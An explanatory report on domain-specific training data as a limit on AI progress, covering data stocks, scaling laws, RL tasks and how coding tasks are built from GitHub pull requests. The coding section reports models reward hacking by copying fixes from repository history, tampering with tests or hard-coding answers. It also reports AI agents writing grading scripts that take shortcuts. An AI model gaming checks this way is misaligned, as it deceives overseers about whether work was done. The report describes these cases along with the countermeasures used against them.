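# Domain-specific training data as a limit on AI progress and timelines

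## What is domain-specific training data, and why might it limit AI?

Domain-specific training data, or domain data for short, is the material from which an AI model learns how a particular field works and how people work in it. Examples include source code and records of how programmers fixed it, recordings of robot arms picking things up, and measurements of proteins and cells. AI companies found some of this data on the public internet and copied it at little cost. Nobody has written down much of the rest, such as what an accountant checks before approving a company's accounts. Before a model can learn from that knowledge, somebody has to record it, buy it or build a substitute for it, and the time this takes may determine how quickly AI learns new kinds of work.

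The three inputs to AI progress are data, compute and algorithms. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train and run a model. Algorithms are the training methods, and better ones produce the same ability with less compute or less data. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks these inputs, estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Training sets have grown more slowly. Epoch AI has estimated their growth at 3.7-fold a year for language models, and its September 2025 report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, gives a figure of 2.7-fold.

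### Where data enters training

A single software bug can show what a unit of data looks like at each stage of training. Suppose an open-source calendar program gives the wrong date after 29 February, and a volunteer fixes it.

Training begins with pre-training, the broadest stage, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text one token at a time. A token corresponds to about 0.8 English words. The bug appears in this text as a few thousand tokens, which include the faulty file, the corrected file and perhaps a forum thread in which users complain. Nobody labels which version is right. From this and billions of other pages, the model learns what code looks like and a fair amount about calendars.

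Demonstrations are recorded examples of someone doing a task, which the model learns to imitate. A demonstration of the volunteer's repair would include every step: the file she opened first, the test she ran, the wrong guess she abandoned, and the line she changed. The public web has plenty of corrected files but far fewer demonstrations, because people seldom publish how they reached their results.

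In reinforcement learning (RL), the model has to find a solution itself. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and the start-ups that supply them, describe three parts. The environment is the software in which the model acts. For the calendar bug, this is an operating system holding the program's files as they were before the fix. The task is the goal, here to repair the fault. The grader scores the result, here with automatic tests that fail on the faulty version. The model makes many attempts, the grader scores each one, and training makes the steps of the successful attempts more likely. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the task, because no attempt scored better than any other. Suppliers therefore have to produce tasks of the right difficulty, as well as enough of them.

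A task can keep producing training data, unlike a page of text. Barber and Denain report that labs reuse successful attempts as demonstrations, and one bug can yield a great many attempts. Epoch AI estimates that for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tens of millions of tokens of human-made material led to trillions of tokens of model-written attempts. A token count is therefore a poor guide to how much people contributed, and no guide at all across fields. In *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), Our World in Data counts words for language, images for vision and timesteps for games, and warns against comparing systems from different domains. Hours of robot video and lines of code can't sensibly be added together to judge whether there is enough data.

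### Quantity, quality and coverage

A lab can be short of data in different ways. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, divides the shortage as follows:

- Data quantity is more of a kind already held, such as more Wikipedia articles, or more coding tasks at the same level of difficulty.
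- Data quality is better examples of skills the data already shows. An expert's step-by-step solution to a hard mathematics problem improves quality, and so does simply throwing bad examples out.
- Data coverage is data on skills not yet shown at all. Forethought's examples are how to operate the machines in a factory, and how to build a financial model in a spreadsheet when the existing data contains only finished spreadsheets.

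For the calendar program, ten thousand more examples of date bugs would add quantity. A senior engineer's repair that removes the cause and not just the symptom would add quality. A recording of the volunteers deciding which of forty reported bugs to fix first would add coverage, because no corrected file contains that decision.

Whether a model needs data from a particular domain depends partly on how much it benefits from transfer, which is improvement in one domain that comes from training on another. If training on code made a model good at accounting, then missing accounting data would hardly matter. Epoch AI similarly considers specialist data crucial where there is no reason to expect transfer, and where collecting the data takes special knowledge or equipment. AI researcher Will Depue goes further in his July 2026 essay *A Stargate for Data*, claiming that wherever models do badly,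 the data is almost always scarce on the web, private, expensive or non-existent. He offers this as an observation, without measurements.

### Stocks and flows

The data stock is the amount of usable data that exists now, and the data flow is the amount added per year. Public text has an enormous stock because people wrote it over decades for reasons unrelated to AI. A field with almost no stock has to rely on the new data added each year.

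In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that the indexed web, meaning the pages a search engine can find, holds about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They estimated that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, but that figure includes posts and pages that no search engine reaches. A lot of web text is junk or repetition, and they expected that even after removing duplicates, developers would find only 10% to 40% of it worth training on.

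The growth rates matter more than the totals. Villalobos and colleagues allowed the web between 0% and 10% growth a year, while training sets were growing about 2.4-fold. If one ignores the web's slow growth, the time until a training set of size D, growing by a factor g each year, reaches a stock of size S is

t = ln(S / D) / ln(g).

With 10 trillion tokens in the largest training sets of 2024, a usable stock of 300 trillion and g = 2.4, this comes to 3.9 years, or 2028. Doubling the stock would postpone the date by less than ten months, so a twofold error in the estimated size of the web makes little difference to the forecast.

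AI also writes some of the new text. Linford (2026), in *A third of the new web is now machine-written*, reports a Pew Research Center analysis of nearly half a million English-language pages. More than a third of those published since ChatGPT's launch showed significant signs of AI authorship. Detection software makes mistakes, so the share is approximate, but the amount of new human text must be well below the total.

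### When data is the binding constraint

Data is the binding constraint on AI progress if extra data would speed progress most, while extra compute or better algorithms would add little. This is a stronger claim than saying that more data would help, which is true of almost any model. The test is to imagine doubling one input and leaving the others unchanged. If a lab with twice the chips and the same data would progress nearly as fast as a lab with twice as much of both, data is not the binding constraint.

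Pre-training shows how the main constraint can switch from compute to data. A lab that runs short of text can train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites work by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on fresh text. A lab with spare chips can therefore keep making progress until that point, after which the returns to further compute fall quickly and new data helps more. The same thing happens in RL when good tasks run out. Barber and Denain warn that without varied, well-made tasks, a lab risks wasting much of any compute it adds, and they call making tasks a key bottleneck.

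Whether data is the main limit may therefore depend on the stage and the domain. Epoch AI considers compute the tighter limit for general-purpose language models, because existing text, images, video and audio could support a few more years of growth, and because reasoning training increasingly uses compute to generate data, as it did with R1. In the same report, Epoch AI accepts that shortages of particular data can matter for particular applications. A lack of data could therefore hold back AI for factory maintenance, for example, while a lack of chips holds back the general model it is built on.

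Comparing labs' spending on data and compute gives a rough outside check on whether data is limiting AI progress. In 2024 Villalobos, Ho and colleagues noted that leading labs spent far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Labs still spend more on compute. Depue puts their payments to all data vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, whereas OpenAI alone, by a projection that Barber and Denain cite, will use about $19 billion of compute for research and development in 2026. By this measure, data is not yet the bottleneck overall. But spending on data could stay low even while a shortage limited progress, if money couldn't quickly relieve the shortage because the data's owners refused to sell or recording it took years.

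### From running out of text to making what is missing

Early forecasters treated training data as one big reserve and estimated when it would run out. In 2022 Epoch (now Epoch AI) projected that language models would use up high-quality text before 2026, with median dates in 2024. Lower-quality text would last until some time between 2030 and 2050, and images until between 2030 and 2060. Epoch said that data might then replace compute as the main bottleneck, but a poll of its staff gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would markedly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

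The 2024 date for running out of high-quality text proved too early, and Villalobos and colleagues revised the forecast in June 2024. They had assumed that good data meant a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, about 10 trillion tokens in total. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. The finding that models can be trained on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five. The new estimate was an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when it would be fully used. The date also depends on how developers train their models. Many train a smaller model on more text than is efficient for training, because smaller models are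 cheaper to run. Doing this moderately would bring the date forward to 2027.

Epoch AI's estimate had barely changed by September 2025, when *AI in 2030* again put the stock of public human text between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens. It expects that frontier training runs could use all of it before 2030. Depue also gives a figure of about 300 trillion tokens of useful public human text, but this is probably not independent evidence, because it matches Epoch's central estimate and he shows no separate derivation. Epoch AI lists 36 trillion training tokens for Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025. If training sets grew 2.7-fold a year from there, they would reach 300 trillion tokens around the middle of 2027. Many labs keep the size of their training sets secret, so some may already be closer to the limit.

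The date when good internet text runs out has become less important than how fast people can make the data that is missing. Forethought judges that the shortage of such text slowed AI in 2025, compared with a world that had more of it, but that new techniques such as RL kept the overall pace up. RL needs tasks and graders, and the web has few ready-made ones outside mathematics and code. Developers also wanted models to do office work, most of which people had never posted online. Depue calls the internet a "one-time civilizational subsidy" to AI, a vast and nearly free collection that nobody will assemble by accident again.

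This differs from adding more general text to the web's supply. Epoch thought in 2024 that paying millions of people to write text for models was unlikely to be economical, according to *The AI gold rush is hitting a 'bottleneck'* (O'Brien, 2024). Companies now pay people who know a particular job for demonstrations and tasks, and a small amount of this narrower material may be very useful. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

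### The disagreement

Depue believes that today's methods, pre-training and RL, are good enough to learn most economically valuable work, given some further algorithmic progress and more compute. In his view, they lack data covering each application, workflow and odd case. If he is right, the speed of automation is "directly rate-limited by our ability to collect data about it", and forecasters estimating when AI will do a given job should ask how quickly people are collecting data on that job.

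Others expect the limit to be overcome, though they differ about how. AI companies might be able to pay enough to open private archives and hire experts in every trade. Skill in well-documented fields might also carry over to poorly documented ones. Forethought puts most weight on AI research done by AI, which would produce far more sample-efficient learning methods, so that a model would need as few examples as a person does, or fewer.

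Depue replies that no learner, however efficient, can extract knowledge that nobody has recorded, and that much working knowledge exists only inside organisations and in people's heads. Forethought accepts that AI would still need data from real workplaces, but thinks a learner as quick as a human apprentice could get enough of it in months. The two sides therefore disagree about how many examples a model needs for each job and how many examples people can supply in a year. Both numbers vary widely between fields.

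## How much does more data improve a model?

More data improves a model by a fairly predictable amount, and each extra token helps less than the one before. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, formulas they fit to many small training runs and use to forecast larger ones. The best-known law covers fresh text in pre-training. Others cover repeated text, data from a neighbouring domain and, more recently, RL tasks and environments.

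### The loss formula

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on. It is the average, over all tokens in the text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct token.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

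L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of tokens the model trains on.
- E is a floor that remains however large N and D become, because nobody can predict every next word.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having too small a model. A sets its size and α how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little data, with B and β playing the same roles.

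The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published did not fit their own results well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the paper and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as the first team later confirmed. The new fit was

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Doubling the data cuts the data term by 22% (2^−0.3658 ≈ 0.78), and ten times the data cuts it by 57%. With the original exponent of 0.2849, the cuts would be 18% and 48%. To halve the data term, a lab needs 6.7 times as much data, or about two years of growth at Epoch AI's estimate of 2.7-fold a year.

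The data term is only a small part of the loss. Hoffmann's team tested its advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The refitted formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.974, made up of 1.817 for the floor, 0.081 for model size and 0.075 for data. Doubling the data would lower the loss to 1.957, and a tenfold increase would lower it to 1.931. The typical probability that the model gives to the right token would rise from 13.9% to 14.1% with twice the data and to 14.5% with ten times as much. The gain is larger relative to what is possible, as the tenfold increase would close 27% of the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor.

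Chinchilla's two shortfalls are about equal because the team balanced them on purpose. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a lab with a fixed compute budget has to trade parameters against tokens, and the lowest loss comes at about 20 tokens per parameter. Few labs still train that way. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists 1.7 tokens per parameter for GPT-3 in 2020 and about 1,875 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and notes that 20 is best only for minimising loss at a fixed training budget. The refitted formula gives that Llama model a size term of 0.173 and a data term of 0.032. By this formula, data was not the main limit on the model, since doubling its parameters would lower the loss about five times as much as doubling its data. These numbers are only illustrative, because Meta used different text from Hoffmann's team.

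### Newer fits, and how far they reach

Recent fits give somewhat lower returns to data. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) fitted the same formula to two newer collections of runs, with 404 and 134 combinations of model size and amount of data, and found β values of 0.24 and 0.31. With these values, doubling the data would cut the data term by 15% and 19%, respectively.

The same researchers, who work at Meta, also object to the formula's shape. It adds the size term and the data term, which implies that an extra token helps a small model as much as a large one. In their measurements, it helped the large one more. They therefore raise the sum to a power k before adding the floor. Setting k to 1 would give the old formula, but they estimate it at between 0.31 and 0.45. In one collection of runs, the change reduced the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% for runs well beyond the fitted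 range. The correction matters less for code and for Hoffmann's original runs, where they estimate k at between 0.77 and 0.90.

Scaling laws predict loss well over small increases in compute. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) used models of 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout its training. That run needed only about three times the compute of the largest run used to make the forecast. The uncertainty is far greater at 300 times the compute. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) looked for every set of scaling-law constants that fitted four published collections of runs at least as well as the standard ones. Depending on the collection, the compute these fits implied for reaching a given loss varied by a factor of 14 to 146. A forecaster can use a scaling law with some confidence for the next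 training run, but a forecast several years ahead needs a much wider range.

### Repeating the same data

The loss formula assumes that a model sees each token once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) and found that up to four epochs, or passes through the same data, work almost as well as fresh text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than an identical model that trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

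They summarised the results by converting repeated data into the amount of fresh data that would do the same job:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant of about 15. D′ replaces D in the loss formula. Training for four epochs is equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much unique data, and training for sixteen is equivalent to one pass over 10.5 times as much. The limit is 16 times as much, however many epochs are run.

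Work published in 2026 also shows that the first few epochs help, but that later ones help less than Muennighoff's formula predicts. The formula cannot represent overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and becomes worse at predicting new ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for overfitting, which in its simplest form is P·R·N/U, where P is a fitted constant. Repeated tokens still reduce the data term, but the penalty grows with every repeat, and faster when the model is large or the dataset small, so eventually another epoch makes the model worse.

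They tested this by training the model that each law predicted would do best. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute, Muennighoff's law gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while the new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The second model did better, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7 compared with 19.3. Strong weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small, reduced the penalty by about 70%.

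*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) directly compared training runs that repeated data with runs of the same size on fresh data. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average repeated token was worth half as much as a fresh one at about 2.7·(D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter, including repeats. This comes to four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300.

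Their most important result for specialist data is that, with a dataset of fixed size, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 to 4 as they increased the model from 127 million to 2 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, which suggests that a lab can't make up for a small specialist dataset just by repeating it. In practice, labs mix such a dataset into a much larger body of text, and Chai and Xiong found that the arrangement of the repeats then matters too. Replaying blocks of text one after another raised the loss at the same token count, as did concentrating the repeats on fewer examples.

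### Transfer from other domains

A lab that is short of data in one domain usually has plenty from others. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much this helps when a model moves from English text to Python code. They trained some models on Python alone and others first on text and then on Python. For each model of the second kind, they worked out how much additional Python a Python-only model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. They named this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that

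D_T = k·D_F^α·N^β.

D_F is the amount of Python that the model actually trained on after the text. Both D_T and D_F are in characters, and N is again the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The fitted values were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. (These exponents have nothing to do with the α and β of the loss formula.)

For a model with 100 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, roughly the length of a short novel, the formula gives a D_T of about 200 million characters. The earlier training on English therefore helps as much as nearly 700 times the Python that the lab collected. With a billion parameters, D_T rises to about 480 million. To reach the same D_T with the smaller model, the lab would need about 30 million characters of Python, or 100 times what it had. Hernandez and colleagues give the same rule of thumb, that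 under these conditions making the model ten times larger helps about as much as having 100 times more domain data.

Pre-training on a closer domain helps more. When half the pre-training data was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. The small model in the example would then have a D_T of about 770 million characters, nearly four times as much as with text alone. The researchers still concluded that training on Python itself was much better than training on other languages.

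The trade between model size and domain data holds only where domain data is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as no more than 10% of the data that would bring a model to within 1% of its best possible loss. Small models with a lot of Python data ended up worse if they had trained on English first, an effect the researchers called ossification. They tested only one target domain and no RL, so the exponents may be quite different for domains such as accounting or protein data.

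A larger model may also be unable to replace some kinds of domain data at all. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds the amount of pre-training data, p, to the picture, and writes the loss in the new domain as

L = (A·p^−α + G)·f^−β + E,

where f is the amount of domain data. As p grows, the first term in the brackets disappears, but G, the transfer gap, does not. If G is close to zero, a lab can rely on general data and needs little from the domain itself. If G is large, only more domain data will bring the loss down. G is therefore a direct measure of how far a shortage of domain data can hold a model back, and it has to be estimated separately for each pair of domains. Hernandez and colleagues suggest a cheap trial along these lines for a lab that is deciding whether to buy more data: train on 1% and then 10% of what it already has, and see how quickly the model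 improves.

### Tasks and environments in reinforcement learning

In RL, a lab can add compute without adding tasks by having the model attempt the same tasks more times. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) studied this case, with a fixed model and fixed training data. As compute grows, the share of tasks the model solves follows an S-curve and levels off at a ceiling. Many popular changes to the training method, such as reordering the tasks, affected how efficiently a run approached the ceiling but did little to raise it.

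He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens when the data changes instead. They varied the number of environments, the number of tasks, and the number of attempts at each task, one at a time over a 32-fold range. Runs with more environments or more tasks received the same total number of attempts and training updates as runs with fewer, so any improvement came from variety and not from extra training. In place of loss, the researchers used minus the logarithm of the success rate on held-out tasks, and fitted a power law to the part of it that training can remove. For a model with 8 billion parameters, working on mathematics with a Python tool, the results were:

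| What increases | Exponent | Cut from doubling | Cut from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 61% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 45% |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 7% | 22% |

The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and domain that the paper tested. The paper presents the order as reliable, but not the exact values, and it didn't test models above 14 billion parameters.

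The researchers counted a change to the tools, the rules or the grader as a new environment, but not a new bug in the same code repository. Outside mathematics, they could also separate such changes from a move to a different "world", meaning another repository, app or website. New worlds had the highest exponent, 0.44, while changes within a world helped about as much as new tasks. In one coding experiment, replacing 64 variants of a single repository with eight variants of each of eight repositories raised the success rate in repositories the model had never seen from 18.0% to 26.1%, with no more compute. Adding tasks achieved almost nothing when there were few environments.

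Smaller studies mostly find that variety helps more than volume, though some of the effects are small. In *Forge* (2026), a model trained on ten kinds of optimisation problem scored 53.6 on unfamiliar tests, while one trained on three kinds, with 3.3 times as much data per kind, scored 53.0. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that a model did better on unfamiliar mathematics tests after training on 20,000 synthetic problems spread over four environments than after training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that tool use improved as environments increased from 50 to 75 to 85. The second step produced a smaller gain, which the paper interprets as diminishing returns, but it also added only ten environments, compared with 25 in the first.

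However, *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) found a benefit from more solutions per problem when it trained a model on worked solutions to school mathematics problems before RL. Sixteen different solutions to each of 463 problems led to results about 7% better than the same total number of solutions spread over many more problems, with one each. This doesn't directly contradict He and colleagues, because the sixteen solutions used different approaches and the model was imitating them, whereas repeated attempts in RL often resemble each other. But it does show that the number of problems is an incomplete measure of variety. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes also varying the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, which usually stays the same throughout training.

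Given these findings, the number of tasks that labs buy is a poor measure of data flow. Ten thousand new tasks in a program a model has already trained on may improve it less than a few hundred in programs it has never used.

### Where the laws stop predicting

Loss is an average over a lot of text, so a model can improve on average while hardly improving in a particular field. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* to track the gaps between different kinds of test text, and argue that the smooth overall trend hides these gaps. A lower loss also doesn't directly show whether a model can complete a task, though the connection is closer for some tests than for others. Bu and colleagues extended their forecasts from loss to scores on standard language benchmarks, with some success. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model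 Capabilities* (2026) found that the best benchmark accuracy for a given amount of pre-training compute has mostly stayed stable over time, except in mathematics, where it has kept rising in a way that a law based only on pre-training compute would have missed.

The deeper limitation is that the formula describes only the quantity of data, because D counts tokens from one mixture and researchers measure L on held-out text from the same mixture. Better data changes the constants, and measuring by how much takes new experiments.

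The formula does not account for what the data covers. Suppose a training set contains no record of an accountant's checks. Ten times as many web pages of the same kind would cut the data term by 57% but teach the model nothing about those checks. The loss would not reveal the omission, because the held-out pages don't contain the checks either. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents, whose performance often collapses when the rules of their environment change. It attributes this to the narrow range of training environments and argues that more data from the same environments would not be enough.

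## How fast can training data for coding be made?

Labs can make training data for coding faster than for almost any other kind of work. Automatic pipelines turn old bug fixes into hundreds of thousands of RL tasks, and the computing costs far less than paying people to build tasks by hand. But most of these tasks are small, and many have faulty graders. Tasks that train a model to run a long project or choose between designs take much longer to make.

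### Why coding started ahead

Programmers were recording their work in a form that suits AI training long before anyone needed it for that purpose. Many open-source projects are on GitHub, a website that stores every version of a project's code in a repository. A user who finds a fault describes it in an issue. A programmer then proposes a change in a pull request, often with tests, which are short programs that check the code's behaviour. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Universe* that such a pull request already contains most of an RL task. The issue states the problem, the change is an expert's solution, and the tests can become the grader.

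Tests are the most valuable part of coding data, because a computer can run them on thousands of attempts without anyone reading the code, while legal contracts have no equivalent. Labs therefore began RL with mathematics and coding, and Barber and Denain report that these are still the two fields with the most tasks. Mathematics problems are easier to produce because many need no environment, but one supplier told them that training on mathematics transfers less well to other skills.

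Most training tasks for coding follow the format established by SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees a reported issue and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests, and it succeeds only if every test passes after its changes.

### Building one task

To make a task from the calendar program that gave the wrong date after 29 February, a builder first chooses the version of the repository from just before the volunteer's repair. The builder then splits the volunteer's change into the repair and the new tests, and hides both from the model.

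The next step is to write the prompt. The original issue often makes a poor prompt because it may be vague, depend on an earlier conversation or describe something other than what the developers eventually changed. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese KwaiKAT team, describes rewriting each issue to state what is wrong, what the corrected program must do and which function names the solution has to keep. Rewriting can reveal too much of the solution. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) had a model write prompts from pull requests and checked 509 of them. Of these, 23% revealed some details of the implementation and 2.4% revealed the solution outright.

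The builder also has to get the old program running by packing it into a container, a sealed copy of an operating system with the right version of every library the program uses. Automatic pipelines fail most often at this step. When Badertdinov and colleagues gave an AI agent one attempt at each repository, it succeeded with only about 20%. In a trial on 103 tasks, allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the best agent's success rate from 27% to 63%. The KwaiKAT team raised its agent's success rate from 16.5% to 57.2% by giving it templates and a library of set-ups that had worked before.

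To make the grader, the builder runs the project's tests on the faulty version and again on the repaired one. At least one test must change from failing to passing, and tests that passed before must still pass, so that a model can't fix one fault by causing another. Some tests give different results from one run to the next, so Badertdinov and colleagues ran each candidate three times and kept only those with stable results. The KwaiKAT team also checks that at least 90% of the expected tests actually ran, because a weaker check can accept a container in which no tests ran.

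Then the builder tests the task against reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the work. Barber and Denain's interviewees said resistance to reward hacking was the most important mark of quality, and one said achieving it takes "many many iterations". A model might find the volunteer's repair in the repository's later history and copy it, so builders delete that history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the well-known benchmark SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026 after finding that some models had copied answers from the projects' histories. Models also tamper with the tests or write the expected answer directly into the code, so the KwaiKAT team also scores how the model worked and removes successes that relied on shortcuts.

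AI agents take shortcuts when they build graders, too. Some of the grading scripts in Chen and colleagues' project searched the source file for the text of the repair instead of running the program, so they would approve broken code that contained the right line. When Claude Opus 4.5 built the scripts, 85% of pull requests yielded one that could tell the faulty version from the repaired one, but only 78% yielded one that did so without a shortcut. The researchers added a model that inspects each script during construction and sends it back if it uses a shortcut.

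### Setting the difficulty

Finally, the builder has the model attempt the task to see how often it succeeds. In a common form of RL, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and training depends on how each score compares with the group's average. Suppose one of 64 attempts passes and scores 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 1/64, so the successful attempt is 0.984 above it, and training makes its steps more likely. If all 64 fail or all 64 pass, every score equals the average, and training has nothing to reinforce.

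With a pass rate of p and n attempts, the chance of getting at least one pass and one failure is

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n.

A model that passes a task 2% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, but a model that passes 0.1% of the time has only a 6% chance. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that nobody has solved may also be impossible, and this is hard to rule out unless a person solves it without seeing the answer.

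Some tasks that are too hard for a model to solve unaided can still produce training data. The KwaiKAT team gave its model hints about what to inspect, without revealing the solution, and the pass rate on tasks it had never solved rose to about 20%. The team then regenerated the successful attempts without the hints, to use as demonstrations.

Tasks also become too easy as models improve. One interviewee suggested discarding a task when its pass rate reaches about 70%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A lab whose models improve at that rate has to keep replacing much of its stock of tasks, so part of each year's production only replaces tasks that have become too easy.

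### Prices and quality control

Barber and Denain's interviews, published in January 2026, are the best available source on prices. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though in rare cases an especially complex software task can cost $20,000. Environments have separate prices. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a good replica of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. A replica can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds just one, because preparing a repository is comparatively cheap.

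A lab that wants to be the only buyer pays four to five times as much. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. At $1,000 a task, a $1 million contract buys about a thousand tasks. These prices come from 18 people in a secretive market, so they are a rough range.

The suppliers' main difficulty is checking the work. One founder said finding experts "isn't that hard, but managing them and doing quality control is hard", and another said this was the only thing keeping the company from earning more. Contractors may secretly have an AI model write their tasks. Suppliers can also use AI to produce website replicas quickly, but a researcher at one lab complained that many are too buggy to be useful. More money would therefore bring in more tasks, but the extra tasks might not be worth training on.

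Cheap tasks cost a lab more than they save if they waste the compute spent on them. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate that compute at about $2,400 per task. They run Mechanize, a company that sells carefully made tasks, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But some buyers seem to agree. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on data suppliers, describes labs that now run experiments to measure the value of purchased data and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. It also says that a lab may turn 100,000 purchased items into 300,000 by varying them, after which the supplier has to find something new to sell.

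### Turning repositories into tasks

Automatic pipelines follow much the same steps without a person checking each task. *SWE-rebench* (2025) produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, all in Python. Its successors extended the method to many programming languages and far more pull requests:

| Collection | Date | Pull requests at the start | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-rebench* | May 2025 | 450,000 | 21,336 | 4.7% |
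| *SWE-rebench V2* | February 2026 | 29.5 million | 32,079 | 0.1% |
| *SWE-Universe* | February 2026 | 33.3 million | 807,693 | 2.4% |

Badertdinov and colleagues narrowed 29.5 million pull requests to 32,079. Of the original pull requests, 8.6 million included tests, and about 806,000 of those were also linked to an issue. Dropping repositories that were unlikely to be worth the effort left 584,000. Only 41,000 of these could be built and had a test that changed from failing to passing. The researchers then used three AI judges to remove about 8,000 with unclear descriptions, and repeated runs to remove another thousand.

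The AI agent that set up the repositories still cost only roughly $1,900 to run, and checking the candidates took 26,400 hours of machine time. That is about six cents and 50 minutes of computing for each task kept. The team also released more than 120,000 tasks with model-written prompts, which it considers less reliable.

Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese company Alibaba, got 25 times as many tasks from a similar number of pull requests. They built about 76% of their candidates, compared with 7% for Badertdinov's team. Much of the difference probably comes from effort and standards. Badertdinov's agent made one attempt per repository and reused the result for all of that repository's tasks. Chen's agent worked on each pull request separately, could revise a failed script over as many as 100 turns, and could write its own test when the project's tests were awkward to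 run. Chen and colleagues concede that some of their tasks have ambiguous descriptions or tests that don't match them.

Chen and colleagues trained a model to imitate 500,000 successful attempts at the tasks, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, from 50.3% to over 61%. Using the tasks for RL raised a smaller model's score on a multilingual version of SWE-bench from about 32% to 42%.

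The largest collection grew 38-fold in nine months, from 21,336 tasks to 807,693, but forecasters can't extrapolate that rate because most of the increase came from processing a five-year backlog of pull requests. Spread over those five years, 807,693 tasks come to about 160,000 a year. If GitHub activity and the share of usable pull requests stay the same, this method will produce roughly that many new tasks each year. Better agents could raise the number by turning candidates that fail today into usable tasks, and private repositories hold more candidates. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are already acquiring failed start-ups for their code.

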